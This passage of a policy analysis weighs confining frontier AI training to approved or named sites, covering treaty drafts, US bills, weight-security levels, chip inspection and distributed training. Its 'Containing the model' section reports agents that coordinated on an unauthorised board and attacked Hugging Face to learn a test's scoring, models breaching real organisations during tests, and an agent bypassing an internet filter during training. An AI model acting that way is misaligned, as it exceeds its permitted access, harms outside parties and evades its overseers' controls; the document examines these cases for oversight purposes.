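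This resembles an approved-site rule for chips, but it does not designate any facilities for frontier training. A company that moved its chips into a monitored facility could run existing models there for customers or, with approval, train a small model. It could not train a frontier model, however well protected the building was. In the example, all three campuses might keep operating as monitored facilities, but the developer could not do the pre-training or reinforcement learning at any of them.

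The draft would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, governments would have to cut the cluster limit to a third each year to keep control of the same capabilities. The limit of 16 chips would fall below one after three years, and inspectors would eventually have to watch home computers. Scher and colleagues prefer to stop the research that makes this necessary. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to check through interviews and whistleblowers.

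Under any rule with a compute threshold, including one that allowed frontier training at approved sites, the authorities must either keep lowering the threshold and confine more and more work, or accept that increasingly capable models will be trained in places the rule does not cover.

One objection is that the plan leaves the chips intact. A country that broke the agreement could expel the inspectors and start training almost immediately. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the chip factories, such a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them, which would give others time to respond. Scher and colleagues accept the extra risk because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI. They rely on inspections to detect violations, and on sanctions or stronger measures to stop them.

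The plan would have major drawbacks, which its proponents acknowledge. The United States would give up its lead in AI, the restrictions would hurt industry and financial markets, and inspections might expose secrets. The proponents did not think either the United States or China was worried enough in 2025 to agree, so they suggest starting with smaller steps, such as transparency measures.

Whether the agreement is worth these drawbacks depends mostly on how likely disaster is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify it. Someone who thinks the chance is tiny, or that developers can reduce it by training carefully, would have little reason to support a ban. But a government could instead use the same monitored facilities to allow frontier training only at approved sites, with inspectors elsewhere checking that nobody was doing it without approval.

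### American measures aimed at buildings

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S.5616) would have used the size of a data centre to decide who had to report to the government. U.S. Senator Mitt Romney introduced it with four colleagues in December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended, and it lapsed without a vote. It defined a covered data centre as a set of machines in one place with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. The bill did not specify a precision, and an H100 is about twice as fast at 8 bits, so 50,000 might have been enough.

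The bill would have required the owner of a covered data centre to report the facility's location and the owner's name to a new office in the Commerce Department. It would have required nothing else of the data centre itself. It set no security standard for the building and would not have stopped anyone from training elsewhere.

The register would also have been incomplete. In the example, it would list the campuses in Texas and Ohio but omit the one in Virginia, which has a fifth of the required capacity at 16-bit precision and two-fifths at 8-bit. It would even omit some sites that could exceed 10^26 FLOP on their own in three months.

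Most of the bill's duties applied to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and available to American users. They would have had to follow government standards for protecting model weights and for reducing chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks during training. Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to evaluate it and send the results to the new office, which could take 90 days to review them and then prohibit the release. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to 10 years.

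Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Biden signed in January 2025, gave the government more influence over particular buildings. It told the Defense and Energy Departments each to look for at least three federal sites that companies could lease for frontier AI data centres. The order defined these as data centres capable of developing, within a reasonable time, a model that roughly matched or surpassed the state of the art, but it gave no figure in FLOP. The departments would offer the sites through a competition, aiming to have the data centres fully running by the end of 2027.

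The main purpose was to build quickly. In choosing sites, the departments were to favour suitable ground, nearby power lines and little harm to local communities. But companies had to describe the frontier training they planned and the security measures they could use, including restrictions on staff access. Where the departments judged it to be in the public interest, the lease would then add conditions:

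- The company would follow government standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, including protection for model weights.
- It would sign an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute to help assess the risks of models at the site.
- It would report its investors, and limit the role of any whom the departments considered a security risk.
- It would take part in regular assessments of what its models meant for national security.

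These conditions would have covered models that a company developed, ran or stored at a federal site. If the Virginia campus in the example had been on leased federal land, the developer would have had to protect the weights to the government's standard and help with evaluations, even though it did most of the training in other states. The lease would therefore have applied to post-training without needing a compute threshold.

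But a company could avoid all these conditions by building on private land, because the order made a conditional offer and did not make frontier training illegal anywhere. In July 2025, President Trump revoked the order and told agencies to arrange financial support for qualifying data centre projects (Federal Register, 2025).

Congress could also use its control of federal land to exclude commercial frontier training rather than host it. The AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* prefers a ban on data centres there. If a ban proved impossible, it would require public research institutions to own and run the data centres, and would forbid military work. Under those terms, commercial developers would have to do their frontier training elsewhere.

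### The moratorium on construction

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would ban building new AI data centres and upgrading existing ones. The bill covers any site that develops or operates AI models at scale, and other data centres above 20 megawatts if they have the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. A separate bill, written by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development.

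The moratorium would last until Congress passed certain laws and expressly ended it. Those laws would have to require federal officials to approve AI products before release, give workers a share of the economic gains, and let communities reject a data centre. They would also have to prevent new sites from raising household electricity bills or harming the environment.

The bill does not specify where a developer may train. If the three campuses in the example already existed, the training run could go ahead as planned, at any size their chips could support. But the developer could not finish a half-built campus or upgrade an old one. Over time, this would limit the amount of frontier training in the United States and keep it at existing sites, though those sites would not need security certification or official designation.

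Senator Mark Warner called the moratorium "idiocy" and said it would simply mean China moved quicker, according to Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"*. The bill is meant to limit this by banning exports of computing hardware for AI data centres or large-scale training to countries without comparable laws. That might slow China down, but it would not stop Chinese companies from building data centres with Chinese chips, so Warner's objection still has force.

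His objection is weaker against an approved-site rule, because companies could keep building as long as new sites met the standard. It could apply to a named-site rule if the government were slow to add sites to the list.

### The same run under three regimes

None of these proposals is simply an approved-site rule for frontier training. To compare such a rule with the alternatives, suppose a country sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and chooses between three laws. All three require the developer to write a safety case, protect the weights, test the model during training and report serious incidents. The first law requires nothing more, the second adds an approved-site rule, and the third adds a named-site rule.

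Under conduct rules alone, the developer prepares a safety case that covers all three campuses and the network between them. It can start training once the chips work and a reviewer has accepted the case. If it must test the model after every 10^26 FLOP, it pauses after about every 12 days of pre-training. It does not control physical access in Ohio, so it has to write security requirements into its contract with the owner.

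At the end of pre-training, the developer encrypts the weights and sends them to Virginia. If the model has a trillion weights, a connection of 100 gigabits per second can transfer them in under three minutes. The duties continue there, and the developer must also isolate the model from outside networks while training it on tasks that use tools. The regulator can inspect all three campuses but does not have to approve any of them in advance.

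Under an approved-site rule, the developer applies for a certificate for Texas, and the owner of the Ohio campus probably has to apply for that one. Suppose inspectors approve Texas on time but Ohio 90 days late. The developer can start in Texas alone and complete three-quarters of the pre-training before Ohio joins, finishing in 105 days instead of 60. A developer that expects frequent delays like this has a reason to use fewer, larger sites, even though the law does not require it.

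Whether the Virginia campus needs a certificate depends on how the law counts FLOP. The reinforcement learning there uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is half the threshold. If the law counts the work at each building separately, the developer can use an uncertified campus for the stage in which the model learns to use tools. If it counts all the compute that has gone into the model, as the FRONTIER Act does for its own threshold, the Virginia campus needs a certificate too. The second method makes more sense if the purpose is to protect the weights, because a thief in Virginia could steal a more capable model than the one that left Texas.

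A named-site rule makes the certificate irrelevant. If the official list contains only a government facility, the developer must request time there and can use its own campuses only for other work. The authority needs a way to decide which company goes first. It also needs enough chips, since finishing pre-training in 60 days would require 240,000 H100-equivalents devoted to this one run.

Now suppose the list includes Texas but not Ohio or Virginia. The developer can do the whole run in Texas in 133 days, with 121 for pre-training and 12 for reinforcement learning. That is almost the same as the 132 days it had planned, because Texas can do the final stage much faster than Virginia. But the run now occupies Texas for more than twice as long, which delays the next model, and the developer can no longer use the chips in Ohio and Virginia for frontier training.

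The differences are also clear when something goes wrong or the developer changes its plans.

| Event | Conduct rules alone | Approved-site rule | Named-site rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fire closes the Ohio campus, and a cloud company offers chips in Iowa | Developer secures Iowa, revises the safety case and moves the work | Developer must also wait for a certificate if Iowa has none | Developer must use a listed site or ask the authority to add Iowa |
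| Inspectors find that strangers can enter the Virginia building | Developer must fix the problem and may face a fine or an order to stop | Building may also lose its certificate, which would stop frontier training by every tenant | Authority may remove the site from the list, but has few others to offer |
| A year later, the developer wants to spend 10^24 FLOP improving the model on a few hundred chips in Nevada | Developer tests the new version and protects the weights | Nevada needs a certificate if the law counts the model's total FLOP, but not if it counts only new work | Nevada must be on the list if the law counts the model's total FLOP, but not if it counts only new work |

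## What confinement would add to security and oversight

In the example of the Texas, Ohio and Virginia campuses, one late certificate delayed the end of pre-training by 45 days. Such delays are worth accepting only if confinement makes training safer in ways that conduct rules cannot. Supporters of confinement can point to four possible benefits: protection against theft, easier inspection, containment of the model, and a quick way to stop a run.

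### Protecting the weights

The usual scale for the security of model weights comes from RAND (2024), whose *Securing AI Model Weights* drew on interviews with 32 security and AI experts. RAND defines five levels by the attackers that a system could probably stop, and each level includes the measures of those below it. SL1 stops only amateurs. The other four add these measures, among others:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Measures that need a building or special equipment | Measures that concern staff, software and copies |
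|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Office security | Few systems hold the weights; staff training; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal hacking groups and insiders | Data centre guarded or locked at all times; searches for intruders and hidden devices | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; more than one person approves sensitive access |
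| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | More guards; isolated storage; hardware that limits how fast data can leave | Integrity tests for staff; vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone | Very few trusted suppliers of software and hardware |

Guards and isolated networks need a building, but any suitable building will do, so a law could require SL3 wherever a developer trains.

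Equipment can do much to protect model weights at any site, for example by limiting how fast data can leave. At 100 gigabits a second, a thief could copy the weights of a trillion-parameter model in under three minutes. If the hardware allowed only one megabit a second, copying them would take about 185 days, giving security staff far longer to notice. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would severely hamper legitimate work.

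Experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible".

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft of part of what SL5 would require, written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from AI developers and government. The requirements are meant to resist a state operation equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The developer would keep its models on a network with no outside connection. Any system that handled the weights directly, including the training chips, would sit in a "weight enclave" that ran only software the developer had tested and signed. The rooms would normally have no windows, and would have shielding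 against radio signals and interlocking double doors. At least two cleared people would have to be present at all times.

Each enclave would have to fit within one facility, although the wider network could link several sites, including city offices. Large amounts of data would move between enclaves on encrypted disks, which could make distributed training impractical. The highest level of security therefore ties the weights to a building. But the developer would choose the building, and the draft lets the company's chief security officer accredit it. An approved-site rule would have somebody outside the company accredit the site, which seems an improvement because a security officer may be under pressure to let training start.

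The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and warns that they cannot add the necessary construction and hardware at short notice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise estimates that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would take years. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

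That uncertainty is the best security argument for a named site. In a Launch Sequence essay, the Institute for Progress (IFP) argues that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier models and defend them against the most capable states. It proposes small government pilot projects, followed by full-scale sites that the government would own and run with private partners. IFP expects the full-scale sites to cost tens of billions of dollars. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost of a large AI data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. A one-gigawatt site would therefore cost tens of billions even without extra security, so IFP's figure gives little idea of how much the security would add.

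The government could build these sites without forbidding training elsewhere. It could offer them to developers, or require SL5 for certain models and let each developer choose between a public site and its own. IFP also suggests that small secure facilities could take in a model whose importance became clear only after training.

An approved-site rule would need a standard to certify sites against, and the existing standards are incomplete. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that they do not sufficiently cover checkpoints and rarely require enough protection against electronic eavesdropping outside classified sites. NIST has begun to fill the gaps with a first draft, released in summer 2026, that contains a threat analysis and some basic recommendations, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the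 law firm Wiley. Inspectors could check guards and doors now, but they do not yet have a finished public standard for the rest.

Even a very secure facility protects only what stays inside it. In *Security*, a 2025 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said AI companies sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own laptops. Know-how is even harder to confine. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that someone can pass on an important training method in a short conversation or learn it by glancing at a screen. A spy who learned the method could use it to train a similar model without taking any weights.

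RAND's SL5 also exempts models in use by customers from full isolation, so confinement would protect a commercial model mainly before its release. It would do more for a model the developer kept for its own research, which is the main case Thiergart and colleagues have in mind.

There is little evidence of how often thieves succeed in stealing model weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case up to December 2025, though RAND had already counted one or perhaps two leading models that leaked. A successful state operation might never become public, so the lack of known thefts is weak evidence that current security is adequate. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes research on hardware that would protect the weights, which might eventually make the building's security less important.

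### Inspecting the chips and their work

Inspectors at a training site want to know whether all the chips are there and what they are being used for. Counting the chips is much easier than finding out how they are used. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) explains how inspectors could do the count for the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. They would first collect the export licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and the delivery records. At the site, they would compare a random sample of chips with the list and take photographs stamped with the time and place.

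The sample can be quite small. If a fraction f of the listed chips is missing, the chance that a random sample of n reveals at least one gap is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 per cent of a site's chips are missing, 299 random checks give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of noticing. That number is almost the same for a site with 10,000 chips as for one with 760,000, so inspectors need fewer checks when the chips are concentrated. They would need about 3,000 checks for ten large sites, compared with about 300,000 for the same assurance at each of a thousand sites. They could also tolerate a small number of missing chips. If 1 per cent of the H100s disappeared from the Texas campus, a thief would have 1,200 chips and would need more than six years to perform 10^26 operations with them.

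But a count is accurate only on the day it is made. *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (Foster, 2025) describes a data centre in Singapore that Nvidia inspected and approved, but that was empty when the inspectors returned a week or two later. Foster, a physicist who sits in Congress, gave no further details, so the account illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

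Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would follow the count with cameras trained on the chips and joint monitoring of the exits. They think countries could introduce both within about two years if they were willing to admit each other's inspectors. Foster suggests an electronic roll call. A trusted device in the data centre sends each chip a coded question that only that chip can answer. A signal travels no faster than light, so an answer within 10 microseconds proves that the chip is at most 1.5 kilometres away:

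distance ≤ ½ × speed of light × response time

This works in any building, provided nobody has extracted the chip's secret key.

To find out what the chips are doing, inspectors start from what the operator declares. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into four parts. Inspectors must confirm that the declared jobs ran as described, that those jobs obeyed the rules, that the known chips did nothing else, and that nobody has a hidden cluster. Several methods could help, each with a serious weakness:

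- **Repeating part of the work.** Inspectors rerun a sample of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust, and compare the results. This can show that the job really happened, but inspectors need access to the developer's code, and no such trusted data centre exists yet.
- **Measuring electricity.** Training and serving customers produce different patterns of power use. However, a developer could disguise training by running it perhaps 20 per cent more slowly. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements from an Nvidia H200 chip, which is a long way from testing a whole data centre.
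- **Recording network traffic.** *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record a digital fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a site. The operator would later have to show that its declared jobs matched the record. A match would not show that those jobs were lawful.
- **Talking to staff.** Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology and can reveal almost any kind of violation. They depend on how many people know about it and how loyal they are.

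Concentration makes this part of the job harder in one respect. Suppose the law requires the operator of a data centre to show that it is not secretly training above 10^26 FLOP. The computing that inspectors cannot explain is

chips × speed × time × (1 − share of chip time verified)

The 120,000 H100-equivalents in Texas, running at 40 per cent of their top speed, can perform about 3.7 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. Inspectors would have to account for about 73 per cent of that chip time to rule out a hidden frontier run. At a site with 760,000 H100-equivalents, they would have to account for about 96 per cent, because a smaller share of a larger site's chip time is enough for such a run.

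Confinement would also give inspectors two jobs. At designated facilities, where frontier training would be lawful, they would check that developers had described it honestly and followed the rules. They would also check that nobody was doing it anywhere else. Scher and Thiergart expect anyone breaking the rules to spread the work over many small clusters, so even with a short list of lawful sites, inspectors might have to watch sites with only about 5,000 chips.

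Making the other sites unsuitable for large training runs could reduce the burden. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of about 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still run models that answer customers' questions in text, but the groups could not exchange model updates fast enough for ordinary large-scale training. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. However, slow links might also prevent lawful work with images and video, and developers might find training methods that need less communication.

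*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that governments could begin physical inspections now, but that inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors permanently stationed at a site, like the NRC's at nuclear plants, would make monitoring more continuous. Staffing would be manageable even without confinement, because only dozens of known sites are large enough to pass 10^26 FLOP in three months. A conduct rule could require each of these sites to register, admit resident inspectors and install cameras. Confinement would leave fewer sites to inspect, but it would close other suitable sites to frontier training.

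A developer may find it hard to prove that its records are complete, however many sites there are. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that companies could easily extend their existing misuse filters to look for forbidden AI research, but would struggle to convince outside inspectors that the filters covered everything. Baker and colleagues add that a rule may be poor even if compliance with it is perfectly verified. For example, inspectors could confirm that a run stayed below 10^26 FLOP without learning whether the resulting model was safe.

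### Containing the model

Several incidents in 2026 gave a fairly direct test of whether location matters once a model starts to act outside its instructions.

The most serious incident began as an OpenAI test of its agents' hacking skills. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that a large group of its agents probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

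Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations dating back to April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the company had misconfigured the tests. A malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

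Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an OpenAI agent got past a filter on its internet access during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run.

In each of these incidents, the model had some route to an outside network, through a gap in its isolation, a badly configured test or a filter that failed. If the developers had physically disconnected the computers, which they could have done in any data centre, the agents could not have reached Hugging Face, the three organisations or the chatbot. Certifying the building would not by itself have prevented any of the incidents, because a government facility with the same connections and the same mistakes would have been just as exposed.

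Supervision mattered too. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the July attack to trace it to its own agents. Disconnecting the computers would have protected Hugging Face, but the agents could still have exchanged messages inside the site. A person or monitoring software had to notice the tens of thousands of messages on an unauthorised board. A rule could require such monitoring wherever the test took place.

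An outside inspector certifying facilities might have found the mistakes first, particularly the misconfigured tests. But developers change their test environments often, so a certificate that lasted several years would be weak evidence of the settings on a given day. An independent check of the network before each high-risk test would address the problem more directly. A rule that covered only training might also not have applied to the July attack or the Anthropic breaches, since both happened during evaluations.

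The UK's AI Security Institute gave an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a task in a fully simulated network. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had switched off OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks, so these figures do not describe the released product, but they suggest that isolation is more important for the newer model. The simulation kept the attacks harmless, and the institute could have run it anywhere.

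A building certified to the draft SL5 standard would have a network suited to containing a model, because the air gap that protects against theft also prevents the model from escaping. However, the draft by Thiergart and colleagues does not yet include measures aimed specifically at a misbehaving model.

### Stopping a run in an emergency

If frontier training happened at only two or three sites, officials could stop all of it by sending someone to each one to cut the power. They would know where to go, and could practise in advance. With many sites, they might first have to find out which ones were training frontier models, and some operators might be slow to respond.

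Officials might also be less reluctant to shut down a data centre that only trained models, because doing so would not cut off any customers. Scher and Thiergart warn that shutting down AI chips could be very costly if hospitals or businesses depended on them. Most large data centres now both train models and serve customers, but a developer could separate the two without moving to a designated facility.

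Conduct rules can also provide a way to stop training. OpenAI halted its September run itself and then paused other work in which its most capable models used tools. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary order a developer to stop training, wherever it was doing so. A physical switch matters when the developer refuses or when a model has interfered with the controls. A law could require every large site to have a switch and staff who know how to use it.

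Foster favours a remote method in which chips would check for a valid licence whenever they started up, and owners would renew the licences perhaps every six months. To prevent any one government from controlling the system, six countries could each hold part of the digital key, and any four could issue a licence together. This could eventually disable stolen or smuggled chips anywhere. The method is much too slow for an emergency, however, and it would not stop a chip that never restarted. Shorter licences would disable chips sooner but give more power to whoever controlled the licences. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action of this kind.

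The main objection to concentration is that an enemy could stop training as easily as the government could. The effect is different for theft and sabotage. Suppose each site has an independent 2 per cent chance a year of a successful attack. If five sites hold the same model, the chance that a thief gets a copy from at least one of them is

1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6 per cent

while the chance that saboteurs disable all five is 0.02^5, or about three in a billion. With one site, both chances are 2 per cent. Concentration therefore reduces the risk of theft but greatly increases the risk of losing everything at once. The real difference would be smaller, because the same attacker might strike several sites, and a government could spend much more on protecting one. It would also be a more attractive target.

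A shutdown at the training site would also not stop copies running elsewhere. If the developer had already released the model, or someone had stolen it, officials would have to shut it down at every data centre that ran it.

### Which benefits depend on the place

| Benefit | What it needs | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Government guards, staff vetting and intelligence support at the highest level | A particular place | The government could offer such a site without banning training elsewhere |
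| Very few sites for resident inspectors to cover | A particular place | Inspectors must still look for hidden training at other sites |
| A single point at which officials can stop all lawful frontier training | A particular place | An attacker could use it too, and copies elsewhere would keep running |
| Outside confirmation of guards, shielding and network isolation before training starts | A certified place | The public standard is unfinished, and settings can change after the visit |
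| An SL5 enclave that someone other than the developer has approved | A certified place | Construction takes years, and staff can still carry know-how out |
| Accurate chip counts and checks on declared work | Good conduct at registered sites | Methods for checking use are immature |
| Fewer copies of the weights and slower transfers | Good conduct | Strict limits may hamper legitimate work |
| No route from a model under test to outside networks | Good conduct | The rule must cover evaluations as well as training |
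| Early detection of agents that exceed their instructions | Good conduct | Somebody must watch continuously and be able to intervene |
| A prompt halt by a cooperative developer | Good conduct | Officials need a physical or remote switch if the developer refuses |

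## Whether a training run can be tied to a place

Guards, resident inspectors and an emergency switch at a designated facility help only if the training happens there. That used to be a fairly safe assumption for the largest runs, but it is becoming less safe because developers can now split pre-training between sites, and because much of the work that makes a model capable happens after pre-training and doesn't need a giant site.

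### Why large runs have favoured one site

The chips in an ordinary pre-training run exchange corrections to the weights after every step, and none can start the next step until the combined corrections arrive. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) points out that one slow or broken chip can therefore stall the whole run.

The main reason for keeping the chips together is the volume of data they must exchange. Suppose the Texas and Ohio campuses from the earlier example train a model with a trillion weights, using 16 million tokens at each step. Their 240,000 H100-equivalents, running at 40 per cent of top speed, finish a step in about one second. Each campus must then send the other 2 terabytes of corrections, at two bytes per weight. Over a link of 100 gigabits a second that takes 160 seconds, so the chips would be idle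 more than 99 per cent of the time. Sending the corrections in one second would require a link 160 times as fast.

Rich developers willing to pay for the network have been able to split large training runs between data centres for years. In its 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models, Google said it had trained the largest of them in several data centres at once, exchanging corrections to the model over its own network. Epoch AI estimates that run used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of its figure for Grok 4. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta with dedicated fibre so that both could work on the same training job.

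### Training with fewer exchanges

Newer methods reduce the need for an expensive network. The best known is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces the idea to federated learning, a way of training one model on many people's devices without collecting their data. Each site starts with the same weights and trains alone for a set number of steps, H. The sites then compare how far their weights have moved, and average the changes:

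average change = (1/M) × sum over M sites of (weights at the last exchange − weights now)

A second algorithm uses this average to update the shared model, and every site continues training from the result. The sites exchange data once every H steps instead of after each one. Their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so updating from the average works less well than combining the sites' corrections at every step.

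Later versions save more by letting a site send the model in fragments and keep training while they travel. A site can also send only the largest changes, in a very compact form, and hold back the rest for a later round. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that sent 64 of every 4,096 values every 30 steps. With the same settings, Texas and Ohio would each send about 27 gigabytes every 30 seconds. The 100-gigabit link could carry that in just over two seconds, which would leave the chips idle about 7 per cent of the time, or hardly at all if they trained during the transfer. Nobody appears to have published a run as large as the Texas and Ohio example using these methods, so it shows only that the network need not be the obstacle.

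Covenant-72B is the largest published model pre-trained over ordinary internet connections. It has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 participants worked on it at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. No one needed permission to join. Software scored each contribution by whether it improved the model, and a blockchain coordinated the work and the rewards.

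Lidin and colleagues report that the chips spent 94.5 per cent of their time computing, with 20 minutes of training followed by 70 seconds of communication. They also report that participants' download speeds were at most 500 megabits a second. These figures are hard to reconcile, because each participant's update should be about 2 gigabytes, and downloading 17 of them, the average number of contributors, would take about nine minutes at that speed. Either the connections were faster than reported or the chips were idle for longer. The discrepancy matters little for a company with its own fibre, but it makes the run weaker evidence that home or office connections are enough.

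Google's Decoupled DiLoCo also removes the need for groups of chips to work at the same pace. A central program combines the updates that have arrived without waiting for the rest. Douillard and colleagues divided their chips into eight groups and matched the usual method on models of up to 9 billion weights, using about a hundredth of the bandwidth. In the longest test, a model with 5 billion weights averaged 69.8 per cent on a set of text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for the usual method. After post-training, the split version was better at mathematics and worse on a test of general knowledge, so again there was no clear loss.

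| Run | Weights and tokens | Separate groups | Reported efficiency | Approximate FLOP | Multiple needed to equal Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion; 1 trillion | Up to 14, over the internet | 82% of time computing | 6 × 10^22 | 8,000 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion; 1.1 trillion | Up to 20, over the internet | 94.5% of time computing | 5 × 10^23 | 1,000 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, longest test | 5 billion; 1 trillion | 8 | 88% useful time with simulated failures, against 58% for the usual method | 3 × 10^22 | 17,000 |

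The FLOP figures use the rule of six operations per weight per token. All three runs used far less compute than frontier runs, and Covenant-72B used about one two-hundredth of the 10^26 threshold in American laws. The models' performance is also modest. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, slightly ahead of Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. Consilience, an earlier 40-billion-weight model trained over the internet, scored 24.2 per cent, about the same as guessing.

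These internet runs are not obviously catching up with the frontier either. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which its developers finished about 16 months earlier. At fivefold growth a year, the compute used in frontier runs would have grown by about the same factor over that period. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but they give no reason to expect volunteers to reach the frontier soon.

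The developers already at the frontier are more likely to split their runs, for reasons unrelated to avoiding a law. One is reliability. Douillard and colleagues simulated a run on 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, and found that the usual method did useful work only 40 per cent of the time, even when it could continue without the broken chips. Dividing the chips into eight independent groups raised this to 80 per cent. The real experiments used thousands of chips at most, but the advantage grows with the size of the run.

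Developers may also spread a run across sites to use spare capacity. In a test with a small model, Google's system used extra chips at scattered locations whenever they were free, and finished in as little as 62 per cent of the normal time. If developers adopted this on a large scale, the sites taking part in a run could change from night to night. An approved-site rule could allow that only if every site that might supply chips were already certified.

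### Where a site begins and ends

A statute that applies to large sites has to define a site, and splitting a run makes the definition easy to avoid. The lapsed U.S. Senate bill S.5616 set its line at a peak of 10^20 operations a second for machines in one place. At 40 per cent of that speed, a site performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second and needs

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

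to reach 10^26 FLOP. Two linked sites of half that size do the same work in the same 29 days, apart from any loss in communication, yet each is well below the line.

The bill's definition goes on to include machines "connected by data center networking at a rate of over 100 gigabits per second". A court could easily read this phrase as describing the wiring inside one site, because the definition begins with machines that are physically co-located, though a regulator might argue that it also covers two linked campuses. Even on the broader reading, the developer could keep the link at 100 gigabits per second and exchange updates less often. This gap would have mattered little in S.5616, which would only have required owners to report these sites. If the same definition decided where training was lawful, a developer could avoid the rule by building two campuses instead of one.

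Scher and colleagues wrote a tighter definition for the treaty they drafted at MIRI. Under it, chips form a single cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines exceed 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". The Covenant participants had connections much too slow to meet the bandwidth test, but their machines were plainly working together, so the last test would cover them.

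That test solves the problem by dropping the idea of a site. Whether two buildings form one cluster depends on what the chips are doing, which nobody can tell by looking at either building. The authorities have to learn it from the developer, network records or a whistleblower. A location rule for split runs would therefore have to require a certificate for every facility contributing to a run above the threshold, and enforcing it would depend on an honest account of the run.

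### Small clusters and falling thresholds

The MIRI draft also shows how much a limit on cluster size depends on technical assumptions. It would leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second at 8-bit precision. If 16 of them achieved half that speed, they would perform 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second in total. A training run at that rate would reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft requires approval, in about a week, and 10^24 FLOP, the level at which its ban begins, in about two years.

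The earlier estimates of 18 days and five years assumed 16-bit precision and 40 per cent of top speed, and these assumptions change the result by a factor of 2.5. The draft accounts for precision by counting 8-bit operations in full. It does not assume that the clusters stay separate. Ten of them, costing about $5 million at 2025 prices, could reach 10^24 FLOP in 72 days if their owners linked them, so the wording about chips working together is very important.

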